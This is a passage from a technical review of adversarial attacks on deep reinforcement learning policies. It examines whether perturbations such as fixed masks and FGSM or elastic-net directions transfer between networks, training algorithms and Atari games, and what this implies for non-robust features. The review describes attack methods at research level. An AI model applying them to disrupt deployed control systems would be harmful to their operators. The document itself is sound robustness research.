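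$$\text{average of } \cos(g_i, g_j) = \|\bar g\|^2 \ge c^2.$$

With hundreds of states, pairing each state with itself hardly affects the average. A mask that succeeds in every state therefore implies that the gradients are positively aligned on average, but perhaps only slightly. If a cosine of 0.1 with the mask is enough to change the action, the average cosine between two states' gradients is only guaranteed to be at least 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees. Tramèr's bound leads to the same conclusion, since it rules out a thousand mutually perpendicular gradients that each have a cosine of 0.1 with one mask.

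A mask also changes which states the policy visits, which weakens even this conclusion. If it makes the Pong paddle drift to the top of the screen early on, the policy spends the rest of the episode in states that look much the same, and the mask only needs to keep working there. A score of −21 shows that the mask worked in enough of the states it led to. The share of states from ordinary play in which the mask changes the action is a more direct measure of transfer between states.

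### From one training run to another

Tekgul's group uses its masks against the same network they were made from, since the attacker first copies that network's weights. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested whether attacks transfer to a different network. They had reason to expect failure, because two image classifiers usually learn from the same photographs, while a game-playing network collects its own training data, and its starting weights influence which screens it sees. Two policies that play a game equally well might therefore respond to quite different features.

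The experiment covered four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms: DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can change in each update). For each game and algorithm, the group trained five policies from different starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum, though Seaquest with A3C yielded only one. While a target policy played, the group perturbed each state using FGSM on a source policy. The source was the target itself, another run of the same algorithm, or a policy trained with a different algorithm. Each result averages ten episodes.

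Direct attacks with $\epsilon$ at 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases, even though rounding to 8-bit brightness would erase so small a change. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations from another run of the same algorithm lowered the score less than direct ones, and those from a different algorithm lowered it less still. Even perturbations from a different algorithm reduced the score significantly in most games, particularly at larger $\epsilon$. Huang and colleagues plot the scores for each game and type of perturbation, and they summarise the loss from transfer by this ordering rather than by a percentage.

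They report an exception for one version of FGSM. Besides the standard version, which limits the largest change to any value, they used versions that limit the $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms of the perturbation. The $L_1$ version makes large changes to the few pixels with the most influence. For most combinations of game and algorithm, $L_1$ perturbations computed from a policy trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed from the target policy itself.

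Two features of the design suggest a simpler explanation for this result than a shared weakness, although it looks like the strongest evidence for one. The first is that the perturbations differ greatly in length. Huang's group gave each version of the attack the budget that changing every input value by $\epsilon$ would use. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, the $L_1$ budget is about 28, enough to switch 28 values from black to white. By this reference's calculation, that change has a Euclidean length of about 5.3, compared with 0.17 for the standard FGSM perturbation. A perturbation about 30 times longer can succeed with much weaker alignment.

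How to interpret transfer also depends on what the perturbation depicts. In the Pong example from Huang's group, the best $L_1$ perturbation adds a fake ball below the real one. A second ball might mislead any policy that has learned to follow the ball, whatever algorithm trained it. Such transfer would reflect a shared response to a visible feature essential to the game, and would be little evidence of shared reliance on fragile patterns. The standard FGSM perturbations, which are spread thinly over the whole screen, are better evidence on that question, and they lost more of their effect in transfer.

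The study has two other limits. First, it compares borrowed perturbations with direct ones but doesn't include random noise of the same size as a control. This hardly matters at $\epsilon$ = 0.001, since much larger noise had little effect on Kos and Song's Pong policy, but it matters more at the larger sizes where transfer between algorithms worked best. Second, all the policies share one architecture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of what the networks learned from the effect of how they are built.

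Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, reported that adversarial perturbations transferred between two DQNs for Pong. They took 100 random observations from the first network's memory of past play and perturbed them separately with FGSM and with JSMA (the Jacobian saliency map algorithm), which changes a few influential pixels. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected a second network with a similar architecture.

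This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The second network learned from the same replay memory as the first, so the test leaves out the difference in training experience that made Huang's question interesting. The comparison counts affected observations, not lost points, and includes no random control. The game offered only three actions, and after ordinary training the policy's win rate was just 51% against a modest computer opponent. A policy at that level may only slightly prefer its chosen action over the others, so many kinds of change could alter its choice.

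Behzadan and Munir then used transfer against a network that was still learning. They trained a replica on the target's observations and used it to generate perturbations designed to make the target choose losing actions. The target's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed network and stayed there. Because the target also trained on the perturbed screens, this result combines the effect of misleading the policy with the effect of training it on corrupted data.

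The tests so far vary one thing at a time. Huang's group changed only the network, computing each perturbation in the same state where they applied it. Kos and Song, like Tekgul's group, kept the network and changed only the state. Korkmaz's 2022 study also applied directions from a single state throughout episodes of the same game, but it is mainly about transfer between games.

### Masks that fail on other networks

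Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, looked for perturbations that do not transfer, in order to detect stolen policies. A mask that fools one network and its copies, but no independently trained network, can serve as a fingerprint. Huang's finding that perturbations weaken in transfer suggested to them that such masks might exist.

To find them, the search maximises a difference between two losses:

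$$\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_V(s+r),\,a_V\big) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[a_V = a_i]\;\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_i(s+r),\,a_i\big).$$

Here $\pi_V$ is the owner's policy, $\pi_i$ is an independently trained policy with the same architecture, and $a_V$ and $a_i$ are the actions they choose in the clean state $s$. The first term rewards a mask $r$ that drives the owner's policy away from its action. The second penalises a mask that does the same to $\pi_i$, and applies only where the two policies agree in the clean state. With several independent policies, the search averages their losses. FLARE then adds the mask to a suspect policy's observations for a short time and checks how often the suspect takes the same actions as the owner's policy. In tests with six policies for two Atari games, stolen copies agreed with the original 100% of the time, and FLARE did not falsely accuse any independent policy.

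So each policy has weaknesses of its own, even among networks with the same architecture and the same game. This is consistent with the evidence of shared weaknesses. If the most harmful directions for two policies have a cosine of 0.9, removing the first direction's projection onto the second leaves a component with 44% of the original length ($\sqrt{1-0.81}$, calculated for this reference). A step along this component, rescaled to full length, would have 44% of the greatest possible effect on the first policy and, in a linear approximation, none on the second. In a space of 28,224 dimensions, a search for weaknesses specific to one policy should nearly always find some.

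The absence of false accusations also does not show that the mask leaves independent policies unaffected. An independent policy passes the check if its actions differ from those of the owner's policy, so the mask could disrupt it and it would still pass, as long as it made different mistakes. The second term of the objective discourages such disruption, but the agreement rate does not measure it.

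Tekgul and Asokan also found that masks from minimal-change searches make poor fingerprints. Such a mask is not designed to be unique to one policy, and the match can fail after someone modifies the stolen network, for example by training it further or removing some of its weights. The match may fail because a minimal mask barely crosses the original network's decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can stop it from working. If so, the length of a perturbation partly determines whether it transfers even to a near-copy.

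### Robot control and agents with a learned model

Recent experiments apply the same tests outside Atari. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, and three of its variants. Each agent compresses the camera image into an internal state, predicts how that state will develop, and chooses actions on that basis. The four agents learn to represent images differently but have the same inference structure, model size and training budget.

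For the transfer test, the group used Reacher Easy, a simulated task in which a jointed arm must reach a target. It computed perturbations on one agent, with limits of 0.02 to 0.16 per pixel, and showed the perturbed images to the other three. The "transfer drop" is 1 minus the average score across these perturbation sizes and the unperturbed case, with scores divided by 1,000. Perturbations computed on the variant called Dreamer-InfoNCE gave average drops of 0.76 to 0.77 in the other three agents, and those computed on the original Dreamer gave 0.55 to 0.56.

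These drops are somewhat inflated because they are divided by a fixed 1,000 instead of the target's own clean score, so they include reward the target would have missed without any attack. Dreamer-Pro, the weakest agent, has an average clean score of 859 over ten tasks from the same suite, and the best agent averages 943. An agent with a clean score of 859 would show a drop of 0.14 even if no perturbation affected it. If clean scores on Reacher Easy are similar to these averages, dividing by them would lower the drop of 0.76 to between 0.72 and 0.75, and the drop of 0.55 to between 0.48 and 0.52 (calculated for this reference).

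As a second reference point, random noise produced drops of 0.18 to 0.40 by the same measure, averaged over the ten tasks, depending on the agent. The transferred perturbations therefore had a much larger effect than noise probably would, although the comparison is rough because it compares one task with an average of ten. The scale does not explain the gap between the two sources, because two of the agents, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro, were targets for both, and the reward they miss in clean play is the same either way.

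It is harder to judge how much of the drop reflects alignment, because even a weak alignment can be enough when the perturbations are large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest perturbations change each pixel by about 41 grey levels, 16 times the limit in the table of Atari masks. The published comparison also leaves out each agent's response to its own perturbations, so it does not show how much is lost in transfer. Perturbations designed to lower the agent's estimate of future reward, or to make its choice of action more random, transferred best, and those designed to create a conflict between the agent's predictions and its observations transferred worst.

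In a separate test of direct attacks, Zhang and colleagues perturbed only some of the frames. Perturbing every second frame still did substantial harm, but perturbing every fourth or sixth frame gave scores close to those under random noise. This agrees with Kos and Song's observation in Pong nine years earlier that a few clean frames let an agent recover, so a mask does its damage because it is present in every frame.

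*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) studies robot policies trained by behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded demonstrations instead of seeking reward. It tests whether universal perturbations transfer between five kinds of policy on three manipulation tasks (Lift, Can and Square), with random perturbations as the control. The policies include a plain network, one with recurrent memory (LSTM-GMM), a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, and the transformer-based VQ-BeT. These differ far more than Huang's policies do, so a shared architecture is less likely to explain any transfer between them.

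The table gives success rates on the Can task. It omits the fifth policy, implicit behaviour cloning, as a target because that policy succeeded only 2% of the time even under random perturbation, so an attack could barely lower its success rate.

| Source of the mask | Plain network | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion policy | VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Plain network | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
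| LSTM-GMM | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Most of the borrowed masks did more harm than the random one, and the mask from the diffusion policy did the most. It defeated the plain network as thoroughly as that network's own mask, and it hurt LSTM-GMM much more than LSTM-GMM's own mask did. A target's own mask should harm it most, so the search must have missed more harmful masks for LSTM-GMM. Some differences in the table are too small to distinguish from the variation between runs, such as that between VQ-BeT's 0.91 under the plain network's mask and its 0.93 under the random one.

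Whether an attack transfers depends on the task as much as on the pair of policies. On Lift, the diffusion policy and VQ-BeT succeeded at least 97% of the time under every mask, including their own. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* attributes this to the task's larger margin for error, which lets a policy succeed even when its actions are far off. If an attack fails to transfer on such a task, that is not evidence that the two policies have different weaknesses.

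On Square, the diffusion policy's mask transferred to the plain network, but the plain network's mask barely transferred the other way. The diffusion policy's mask cut the plain network's success rate to 0.04, compared with 0.64 under random perturbation. The plain network's mask left the diffusion policy at 0.93, compared with 0.96 under random perturbation. The angle between the two masks is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain this difference. The diffusion policy may have wider margins between good and bad actions, or its mask may exploit a pattern that also affects the plain network, while the plain network's mask exploits one that has little effect on the diffusion policy.

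For this reason, transfer scores cannot be used to infer the cosine between two networks' adversarial directions. All of the experiments above measure transfer only by lost reward, failed tasks or changed actions. Huang's group came closest to being able to measure the cosine, because their attack already calculated the source network's gradient in every state the target visited. They would have needed only the target's own gradient in each of those states. The scores show that networks trained on the same task often fail under the same perturbations. With steps as long as these experiments allow, that could happen whether the networks' most sensitive directions nearly coincide or are only slightly closer than chance.

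## Transfer from one game to another

In a 2022 AAAI conference paper, Korkmaz tested six Atari games and found that a perturbation computed for a network trained on one game often harms networks trained on others. There was no obvious reason to expect this, because the networks are trained on different screen images and different tasks, such as steering a climber up a building or moving a paddle in Pong.

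### The design

Korkmaz trained the policies with DDQN and prioritised experience replay, which trains the network more often on past experiences where its value estimates were most wrong. To get a direction, she let a policy play an episode, picked one state at random, and ran the Carlini-Wagner or the elastic-net search in that state. She rescaled the result to length $\kappa$, at which random noise is nearly harmless, and added that same vector to every state of another episode.

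She used the same $\kappa$ for both search methods. Gaussian noise of that length had impacts of 0.027 to 0.078 in the six games. She gives no numerical value for $\kappa$, so the size of her perturbations can't be compared in grey levels with that of the fixed masks that Tekgul and Marchal tested.

The experiment has three main settings, each testing the direction further from where it was found. In the individual-state setting, the search finds a new vector for every state the policy visits and applies it only to that state. Korkmaz uses this direct attack as the baseline. In the same-game setting, the vector comes from one random state of one episode and is added to every state of a different episode played by the same policy. In the other-game setting, the vector comes from a random state of a different game and from the policy trained on that game. It can be added because preprocessing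 turns every Atari screen into an array of the same size, with 28,224 values.

The same-game and other-game settings differ in both the network and the game. The main experiment does not separate these two changes, because it does not test a vector from a second network trained on the target's own game. If the impact is smaller in the other-game setting, the change of network may be enough to explain it, since Huang and colleagues found that perturbations weakened when transferred between networks trained separately on the same game.

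Each reported impact is an average over ten episodes, and its standard error reflects how much the episodes differ. Korkmaz does not report how many networks she trained for each game or how many random states she drew. If there was one network per game, the study compares six networks, and the standard errors do not measure how much the results would change with another training run or starting state.

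### Impacts in the six games

The table gives the impacts for elastic-net (EN) and Carlini-Wagner (CW) directions. The standard errors are at most 0.063, except in TimePilot, where they reach 0.118. The averages in the last row were calculated for this reference.

| Target game | Fresh in each state, EN | Fresh in each state, CW | Same game, EN | Same game, CW | Other game, EN | Other game, CW | Gaussian noise |
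|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.646 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.334 | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 | 0.045 |
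| Average | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Elastic-net directions from another game did far more harm than noise in five of the six games. In Pong, an impact of 0.946 corresponds to a final score of about −19, if the clean score is 21 and the worst possible score is −21. The result for TimePilot is less certain, because the impact exceeds that of noise by 0.28, only about twice the standard error of the difference (about 0.13, calculated for this reference).

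Moving elastic-net directions to another game reduced their average impact only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.75. In JamesBond, the impact rose from 0.612 to 0.910.

The direct attack, which uses a fresh vector in every state, was a poor baseline. In all games except TimePilot, one fixed vector from the same game did at least as much harm when both attacks used the elastic-net search. In JamesBond, the direct attack did hardly more harm than noise with either method. Korkmaz calls this result "extremely surprising" and attributes it to the fixed vector consistently pushing the policy towards one action, while fresh vectors push it towards a different action each time.

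If she is right, part of a vector's effect comes from staying the same throughout the episode, and a vector from another game also stays the same. The borrowed direction may therefore have reached its JamesBond impact of 0.910 only by making the policy repeat one unhelpful action. That impact does not mean that the direction lies close to the JamesBond policy's own weakest directions.

### Why the choice of search method matters

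Carlini-Wagner directions from another game had impacts of 0.022 in BankHeist, 0.036 in CrazyClimber and 0.017 in TimePilot, all slightly below the impact of Gaussian noise in the same game. The impact in JamesBond was 0.304, while agents in RoadRunner and Pong lost nearly all their performance. The impacts averaged 0.38 across the six games but varied too widely for that average to describe any one game well.

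This split limits the claim that high-sensitivity directions are shared across games. For half of the games, whether a direction transfers depends on which penalty the search used. Both searches look for a nearby observation at which the policy acts differently, and both vectors have the same Euclidean length, so either search should find directions that transfer if two policies share most of their sensitive directions.

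This is clearest in CrazyClimber. A Carlini-Wagner direction from the game itself had an impact of 0.956, so the policy is vulnerable to such vectors. A Carlini-Wagner direction from another game had no measurable impact, although an elastic-net direction from another game had an impact of 0.993. The failures in BankHeist and TimePilot are weaker evidence of differences between games, because even Carlini-Wagner directions from these games had impacts of only 0.118 and 0.228, neither clearly above noise given the standard errors. A method that seldom finds a direction that works across the states of one game is unlikely to find one that works across games.

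Korkmaz concludes that the elastic-net search is "more consistent" at identifying high-sensitivity directions. On this view, the shared directions exist but the Carlini-Wagner search often misses them. That is possible, since a failed search does not prove that the directions are absent. But the general claim then depends on one search method, which produces an unusual kind of perturbation.

An elastic-net vector concentrates its change in few pixels. A vector of length 1 changes each input value by 0.1 if it is spread equally over 100 values, but by only 0.006 if it is spread equally over all 28,224 (calculated for this reference). The larger changes can create spots that stand out from their surroundings. Concentrated perturbations also transferred best in the study by Huang and colleagues, but they were much longer than the others tested there. Korkmaz's vectors all have the same Euclidean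 length, so her results suggest that concentration itself helps transfer.

If so, the transfer may have little to do with faint patterns that predict the right action. Networks for different games might all react to small, high-contrast spots because such spots usually represent balls, bullets or enemies. This sensitivity would be a shared weakness and arguably a shared feature, but not clearly a non-robust one, because a limit on how much any single pixel can change could exclude many elastic-net vectors while allowing Carlini-Wagner ones.

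### Which games supply and receive harmful directions

Korkmaz also paired every game with every other, using only elastic-net directions. In the resulting matrix, rows are the games that receive the perturbation and columns are the games it comes from. The six diagonal cells are same-game results, and the other 30 are transfers between games.

RoadRunner stands out because directions computed on its policy harm the policies for other games, and directions from other games harm its policy. The table above is consistent with the latter, since RoadRunner and Pong are the only games in which borrowed directions from both search methods had impacts above 0.8.

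In half of the six games, at least one direction from another game did as much harm as the game's own direction, or more. This does not show that the source game hardly matters, because each game has only one direction of its own and five from other games. If all six directions were equally harmful on average and varied only by chance, the most harmful of the five would beat the game's own direction five times out of six (calculated for this reference). A rate of one half would suggest that a game's own direction keeps some advantage, although six games are too few to establish this.

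The same issue affects the table's other-game columns, because Korkmaz does not state which game each direction came from. If the table showed only the most harmful of five sources, it would overstate how well a typical direction transfers. For example, if impacts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be 0.5, but the highest of five would average 0.83. The three Carlini-Wagner results at noise level make this kind of selection less likely, unless she chose the sources by their elastic-net results and used them for both methods.

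A row or column in the matrix can also be high without a special link between two games. A fragile target policy raises its whole row, and a source vector that happens to disrupt many policies raises its whole column. Testing whether two particular games share something would require checking whether the impact for that pair is higher than expected from its row and column averages. RoadRunner's high values as both source and target fit a general property of its policy and vectors as well as they fit features shared with each of the other games.

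Korkmaz adds in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the study for the research institute Mila, that the damage is uncorrelated with how similar two games look. She measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images using the internal responses of an image-recognition network and is meant to match human judgement. The post gives no correlation coefficient. Six games form only 15 pairs, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A moderate relationship could easily go undetected, particularly if fragile targets account for much of the variation.

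If the finding holds, it is evidence against the simple explanation that perturbations transfer because some games look alike. It is also a problem for Korkmaz's own view, since we might expect games that contain the same patterns to look more alike than games that do not. She could reply that non-robust features are too faint to affect a measure based on human perception. That reply is consistent, but it means that LPIPS cannot confirm that the features are present either.

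### Four versions of the network in Pong

In an appendix to the longer version of the paper, Korkmaz asked whether the result depends on the network's design. She computed directions on a DDQN with prioritised replay and a dueling architecture. A dueling network separately estimates how good a state is and how much better each action is than the others, then combines the two into Q-values. She added the directions to the observations of four kinds of Pong policy.

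| Target policy | Gaussian noise | Direction from Pong | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| DDQN with prioritised replay | 0.075 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
| DDQN with dueling | 0.036 | 1.0 | 0.966 |
| DDQN with both | 0.041 | 1.0 | 0.981 |

All the computed directions were highly damaging, with impacts from 0.966 to 1.0. In the first three rows, the Pong directions also come from a different network than the target, so these rows test transfer between networks within one game, which the main experiment does not. Korkmaz concludes that the different architectures "share the same non-robust features".

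The test supports a narrower conclusion because it cannot show whether the policies' shared convolutional architecture causes the transfer. All four policies process the screen through the same arrangement of filters. Prioritised replay changes which stored experiences the network trains on, but not its architecture. Dueling changes the last layers, but in its standard form it keeps the convolutional layers.

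Pong is also the least informative game for such a comparison. In the main table, every computed direction had an impact of at least 0.946 on the Pong policy, whatever the method or source. When nearly every perturbation brings the score close to its minimum, the results cannot show whether one network shares more with the source than another does. BankHeist or TimePilot, where impacts vary widely, would have been a more demanding test.

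### Do the shared features belong to the games?

Korkmaz argues by elimination that the directions originate in the set of environments in which the policies learned. Because the directions do harm across states, games, training algorithms and architectures, she rules out each of these as the origin and concludes that the directions are "a part of the learning environment resulting from learning non-robust features". Her evidence on training algorithms comes from policies trained with SA-DDQN to resist perturbations. Elsewhere in the paper, she writes more cautiously that directions correlate across games "in several cases".

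For the elimination to work, the study would have to rule out everything else the policies share, including their preprocessing and, in the standard design, the layout of their filters. The first layer's filters usually cover 8 by 8 pixels and move in steps of 4, so a pixel in the interior of the screen falls under four filter positions and a corner pixel under only one (calculated for this reference). Every network of this design is therefore built to respond more to some parts of the screen than to others, before it has learned anything about a game. This difference is too small to explain the Atari results by itself, but it shows that networks can share sensitivities that don't come from any game.

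Transfer may also occur because the target policy is fragile. A policy that fails under many different perturbations will appear to share a weakness with every source. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) contains a clear example from a simulated hopping robot. Of the states that were unsafe for a policy trained with PPO, 98% were also unsafe for one trained with A2C, but only 13% of the A2C policy's unsafe states were also unsafe for the PPO policy. The shared states are the same in both directions, so if both sets were complete, the A2C policy would have about 7.5 times as many unsafe states (calculated for this reference). The 98% mostly reflects how easily the A2C policy fails.

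Pong and CrazyClimber policies may be similarly fragile. A Pong policy has to meet the ball repeatedly and loses a point whenever the paddle doesn't arrive in time. In CrazyClimber, Korkmaz found that a constant push towards one action left the player stuck in a single state, so a perturbation that works at one bad spot can ruin a whole episode. But fragility is not the full explanation, because Gaussian noise barely affected either policy and only perturbations with some kind of structure disrupt them.

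The choice of control matters here because Gaussian noise has no spatial pattern, whereas an elastic-net vector is concentrated and may form coherent shapes. The comparison shows that the elastic-net vector has a property that noise lacks, but not that the property comes from what another network learned. A better control would shuffle the vector's values into random positions, which preserves its length and the number of changed pixels but destroys the pattern. Structured changes can do harm even when they are not derived from a network. Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that image changes computed without access to a policy are competitive with adversarial directions.

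Even if the borrowed directions carry information about the target, they may carry very little. In the linear example above, a cosine of about 0.06 was enough for a borrowed direction to change every action at a step length where noise was still harmless. Two directions have this cosine if each has a cosine of 0.25 with a common direction and they are otherwise unrelated. The common part would then make up about 6% of each vector's squared length, and the other 94% of the borrowed vector's would be specific to the source (calculated for this reference). The impact scores do not show whether the overlap is this weak or the directions are nearly identical.

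Her later paper *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the 2022 result more strongly, as evidence of "an underlying approximately linear structure" in what deep policies learn. Transfer between games does not imply such a structure, because two policies can both be linear and still have unrelated weights.

None of these alternative explanations has been shown to be correct, and several could apply at once. Korkmaz's interpretation also remains possible, because Atari games share visual conventions, such as small moving objects on plain backgrounds, and networks could learn similar fragile responses to them. But the experiment would probably have given similar results if the shared network design had been responsible.

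### Related tests and the lack of a replication

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the cross-game experiment, on Atari or on other video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Directions Across MDPs*, a 2022 presentation listed on the NeurIPS website, has the same abstract as the AAAI paper and describes the same study. Tekgul and Marchal's experiments with fixed masks support the same-game result, but they did not move masks between games. The robotics experiments by Zhang and colleagues and in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* compared only policies for the same task.

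*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an attacker who cannot interact with the target's environment and can only eavesdrop on signals between the agent and the environment. The attacker trains substitute networks on related tasks and uses them to compute perturbations, which the paper reports can severely degrade the target's performance. This shows that a substitute network doesn't need to have learned the target's exact task. But the paper doesn't test transfer to an unrelated game, because the signals come from the target's own environment.

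Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, came closer to isolating the effect of the task. Using two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they trained an attacking network that takes in an observation and outputs a bounded perturbation. The network trained against several substitute policies at once, which differed in one respect, and then attacked a policy with a setting it had not encountered. For each robot, they varied the dynamics in 21 ways, the reward function and the action space in 5 ways each, and the training algorithm and the network structure in 4 ways each.

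The attacks transferred well to new dynamics, network structures and action spaces, sometimes doing more damage than attacks with full access to the target. They were generally weaker when the reward function was new, though they still had some success on Walker2d. Pan and colleagues consider the weaker transfer reasonable because a new reward function defines a different task, which changes the policy more than the other variations do.

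On the walking robots, changing the reward function weakened transfer, even though the body and the observations stayed the same. Changing the Atari game alters the reward, the images and the rules, yet the average elastic-net impact fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. The attacks differ, since Pan's group adapted each perturbation to the current state and Korkmaz reused one vector. Still, a larger drop would be expected if transfer depended on patterns that help with a particular task. The small drop fits better with a cause that has little to do with the task, such as the network design or a general sensitivity to concentrated changes.

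*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) transferred learned attack strategies between Atari games. A separate method, PGD, which repeats the FGSM step several times, produced the perturbations. Almost every strategy worked less well in a new game than in its original one, with losses of up to 90% in some cases, and the paper concludes that attackers need to retrain or fine-tune their strategy for each new game. This doesn't contradict Korkmaz's result, because an attack strategy can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's sensitive directions. For instance, the critical moments of the new game may look different.

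The most recent evidence is indirect and comes from defences. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input, each specialised for one suite of manipulation tasks. Under an attack on two camera views, the undefended policies for the Goal and Long suites succeeded in 22.2% and 10.0% of attempts. A defence learned by a policy on the Spatial suite and transferred directly to these policies, without adversarial training on the new tasks, raised success to 87.2% and 68.6%. A defence learned on the Object suite raised it to 80.0% and 60.6%.

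A defence that works on new tasks must counter something the policies have in common, so this is good evidence of a weakness shared across tasks. The defences were not interchangeable, however. Averaging the defences from several suites gave 76.6% on Goal, less than either the Spatial or the Object defence achieved alone, and reaching 95.4% required a more careful way of combining them. The defence is an update to the policy's weights, so the source and target networks must match. As with the Atari policies, the weakness could therefore come from a network design or earlier training that the policies share, rather than from the tasks.

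## What the changed actions show about the features policies use

An adversarial direction corresponds to a non-robust feature only if the pattern it alters helps a policy play when the screen is unperturbed. A direction can harm policies in several games without meeting this condition. Researchers have tested the condition for image classifiers by training new networks on perturbed images, but the main evidence for Atari policies is a record of which actions a perturbation causes.

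### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues reasoned that if a perturbation adds a pattern that really predicts a class, a new network should be able to learn the class from such perturbations alone. For each training image, they picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign the image to that class, and changed the image's label to match. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "deer", although a person would still see only a cat.

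The group trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
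| Target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random targets make an image's visible content unrelated to its label, while fixed targets make it misleading. If every cat in the training set is labelled "deer", a network that learns the shape of a cat will call a clean image of a cat a deer. With fixed targets, a classifier that relied on visible content would therefore score close to zero, so the 43.7% has to come from the perturbations.

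The random version is less conclusive because a perturbation can also slightly alter the robust, visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that a network can get some of its accuracy from these alterations. The version with fixed targets rules this out as the main explanation, because any reliance on visible features lowers the score there.

Ilyas's group also trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training. This supports the group's view that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share fragile patterns.

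### Perturbations that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a perturbation can fool a network without containing anything another network could use. He trained a target classifier $f$ and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different starting weights. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, he then searched for a small perturbation that minimises

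$$L(f,x,t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. Tekgul and Asokan later used a similar objective to find masks that identify a single Atari policy.

Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations and with ordinary ones from PGD, always using the next class in the list as the target. In the table, "clean accuracy" is how often the newly trained classifier gives a clean image its correct label. "Next class" is how often it instead gives the label that the visible content was paired with in training.

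| Perturbation | Fools its own network | Transfers to a new network | Clean accuracy | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations almost always fooled the original network but rarely transferred to other networks, and a classifier trained on them learned only the visible content. Even ordinary PGD gave mixed results, and under the $L_\infty$ limit the new classifier followed the visible content more often than the perturbations.

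Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their trend, since a new network also learns nothing from perturbations that do not transfer. For classifiers, then, transfer is reasonable evidence of a useful feature. It is unknown whether this holds for networks trained on different games, because every network in these experiments learned the same classes from the same kind of photographs.

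Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 examples changed its answer on almost every test image when pixels shifted by 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. Q-learning also fits noisy targets, because each target includes the network's own estimate of future reward. Policies might become fragile in the same way, although Nakkiran tested only classifiers.

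### Whether usefulness depends on the learning objective

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature is truly useful only if it helps under several learning objectives. They used the method of Ilyas's group to build one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust features. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: supervised learning from labels; contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of an image; masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise.

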